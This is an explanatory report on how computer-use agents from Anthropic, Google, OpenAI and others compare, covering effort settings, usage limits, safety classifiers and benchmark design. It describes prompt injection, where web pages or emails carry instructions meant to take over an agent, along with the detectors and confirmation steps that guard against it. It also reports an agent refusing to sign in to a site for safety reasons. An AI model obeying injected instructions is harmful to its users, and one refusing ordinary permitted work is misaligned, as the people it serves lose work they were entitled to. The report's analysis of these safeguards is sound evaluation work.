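A company that sells an agent chooses its prompts and default settings. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld at maximum reasoning effort but set the default effort to high. Users of its chat app and of Cowork, its agent for office work, can change this setting.

For OSWorld tasks, the lower default probably makes little difference. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, came close to its best success rate at high effort while using about half as many output tokens as at maximum effort. The Claude 4.6 models gained nothing from effort settings above high. However, if those tests used the 16,000-token limit in the guide's sample code, they may have understated the benefit of maximum effort.

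The difference in settings is larger for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran most of the model's published benchmarks at maximum effort, but a developer who doesn't choose a setting gets medium, three levels lower, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The effect of lower effort probably depends on the length of the task, since in Aggarwal and colleagues' speed tests, low effort lowered GPT-6 Astra's score far more on OSWorld 2.0 than on OSWorld.

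Effort can also change how soon an agent asks for help. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that at lower effort, Claude tends to ask the user for more context instead of spending tokens working something out. The arena's users often gave agents credit for such questions, while OSWorld gives none.

Subscribers also have a usage limit, which Anthropic measures in tokens for its chat app and Cowork. Suppose someone's allowance covers 40 tasks at maximum effort, and the agent completes 83% of them, or about 33. If high effort uses half the tokens per task and the agent completes 80%, the same allowance covers 80 tasks and the agent completes 64. Maximum effort would give the better benchmark score, but the subscriber would get about half as much work done.

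Some products aren't available on every plan. Google first offered Auto Browse, the agent in its Chrome browser, only to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, according to *We let Chrome's Auto Browse agent surf the web for us*.

### Safeguards and confirmations

Claude Opus 5.5 has safety classifiers that can block requests they flag as dangerous. When they intervened in Anthropic's benchmark runs, an older Claude model completed the task instead. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, used no replacement model when it tested Opus 5.5 on Zapier's benchmark, AutomationBench, so every intervention counted as a failure. Anthropic says the score was lower than the model would achieve in practice.

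That is true only for customers who have set up a replacement model, because the developer's software receives a refusal when the classifiers decline an API request. For a product without a replacement, Zapier's method is the more realistic test. AutomationBench agents work through API calls instead of the screen, but a refusal would interrupt a computer-use task in the same way.

Other safeguards protect against *prompt injection*, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. Anthropic's detectors run automatically if a developer uses the company's standard computer-use tool, but not if the developer has built a custom one. Two products with the same Claude model can therefore differ in how well they resist such attacks.

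Google leaves more of this to the customer. Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, describes two optional safeguards for companies. One stops a task when it detects a prompt injection, and the other requires the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* says the developer's software may end the run if the user refuses.

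Anthropic also advises developers to have the agent pause before it submits a form, buys something, sends a message or changes data. Under that rule, an agent asked to send Pam $100 would wait for approval before making the transfer. The pause would take a few seconds if the user was watching and might catch a payment to the wrong person, but the task would fail if nobody was there to approve it. OSWorld runs that use the Hugging Face prompt don't include this pause.

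### Logins and blocked sites

Agents in MyPCBench start logged in, but a product may have to get past the login page. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, asked several agents to build interactive charts on a site called Observable. Anthropic's computer-use agent refused to sign in for safety reasons. The testers' virtual environment didn't let them take over, sign in and hand back control, so the agent scored zero. That score doesn't measure how well it would have made the charts. An agent that works in the user's own browser could avoid the problem, since the user is often already signed in.

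Websites may also block an agent, as some did in TinyFish's run of Online-Mind2Web. Blocking can depend on the network connection, so a browser extension on a home connection may reach a site that blocks an agent in a data centre. Some agents also give up too easily. In MyPCBench, agents missed 129 criteria because they stopped at an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, an error message, a slow page or a pop-up.

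### Independent tests of products

No published test seems to give ChatGPT's agent, Claude in Chrome, Cowork, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Copilot Studio the same tasks under the same conditions and report how many each completes. The broadest comparison comes from Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting web data. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company rated 45 agents on ten functions, such as filling in forms, making purchases and switching between tabs. Claude for Chrome and Amazon's Nova Act scored 18 out of 20, and ChatGPT Desktop and an agent called Fellou scored 17.

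Decodo based these scores on both practical tests and the companies' documentation, so an agent that scores 18 out of 20 doesn't necessarily complete 90% of its tasks. A one-point lead is also too small to base a choice on. According to TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, results varied by category, and Decodo advises people to choose an agent for the work they have in mind.

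Reviews by journalists and companies show what using a product is like, but they cover too few tasks to rank the products. A Consumer Reports writer spent several days with OpenAI's Atlas browser, Comet and Copilot Mode in Microsoft Edge. DreamHost's *We Tested 5 New AI Web Browsers* describes a shopping task in which Atlas reached the checkout on Amazon but felt slower than Comet, though one purchase can't show which is more reliable.

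The best-controlled test on people's own requests compares models rather than products. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people spent three weeks using an agent that ran on GPT-5 and worked with the screen readers on their own computers. The researchers collected 1,258 commands in 12 applications, mostly Microsoft Office programs, and later gave the same commands to four other models in the same harness. Four people judged the results.

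| Model | Commands completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet could be due to chance, and the commands may have favoured GPT-5. Some participants stopped trying certain kinds of task after GPT-5 repeatedly failed at them, so the set of commands probably contains fewer tasks that GPT-5 found hard. Some also kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents. The success rates therefore cover only the work people were willing to hand over, which is narrower than what they do on a computer.

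Each model only partly completed the task in about a third of its attempts. Many failures involved controls that weren't in view. When asked to password-protect a Word document, for example, the model looked for the command under the Home tab instead of Review. Kodandaram and colleagues gave every model a screenshot and a text description of the controls, so these failures weren't simply problems with reading small icons.

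### Why a controlled comparison is hard

A fair test of products needs accounts that the tester can reset, because agents will send messages, place orders and delete files. MyPCBench's imitation websites meet this need for a model running on the test machine. But a product whose browser runs on its maker's servers couldn't reach those sites unless the tester put them online. A product that works only in Chrome couldn't use the desktop's Firefox.

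The number of runs is another obstacle. Suppose two products complete 60% and 70% of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester would need about 350 tasks for each product, or somewhat fewer if they compared results task by task. Six products would take about 2,100 runs. At ten minutes each, someone would have to be there for 350 hours to sign in and approve actions. Usage limits could spread the work over weeks. A company might change the model or the default effort setting in the meantime, so the last runs could test a different product from the first.

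The tester also needs a rule for what to do when a product asks for confirmation. Approving every request is consistent, but it lets through mistakes that an attentive user would stop. It is more realistic for the tester to judge each request, but then the score depends partly on the tester, and a product that asks more often gets more human help.
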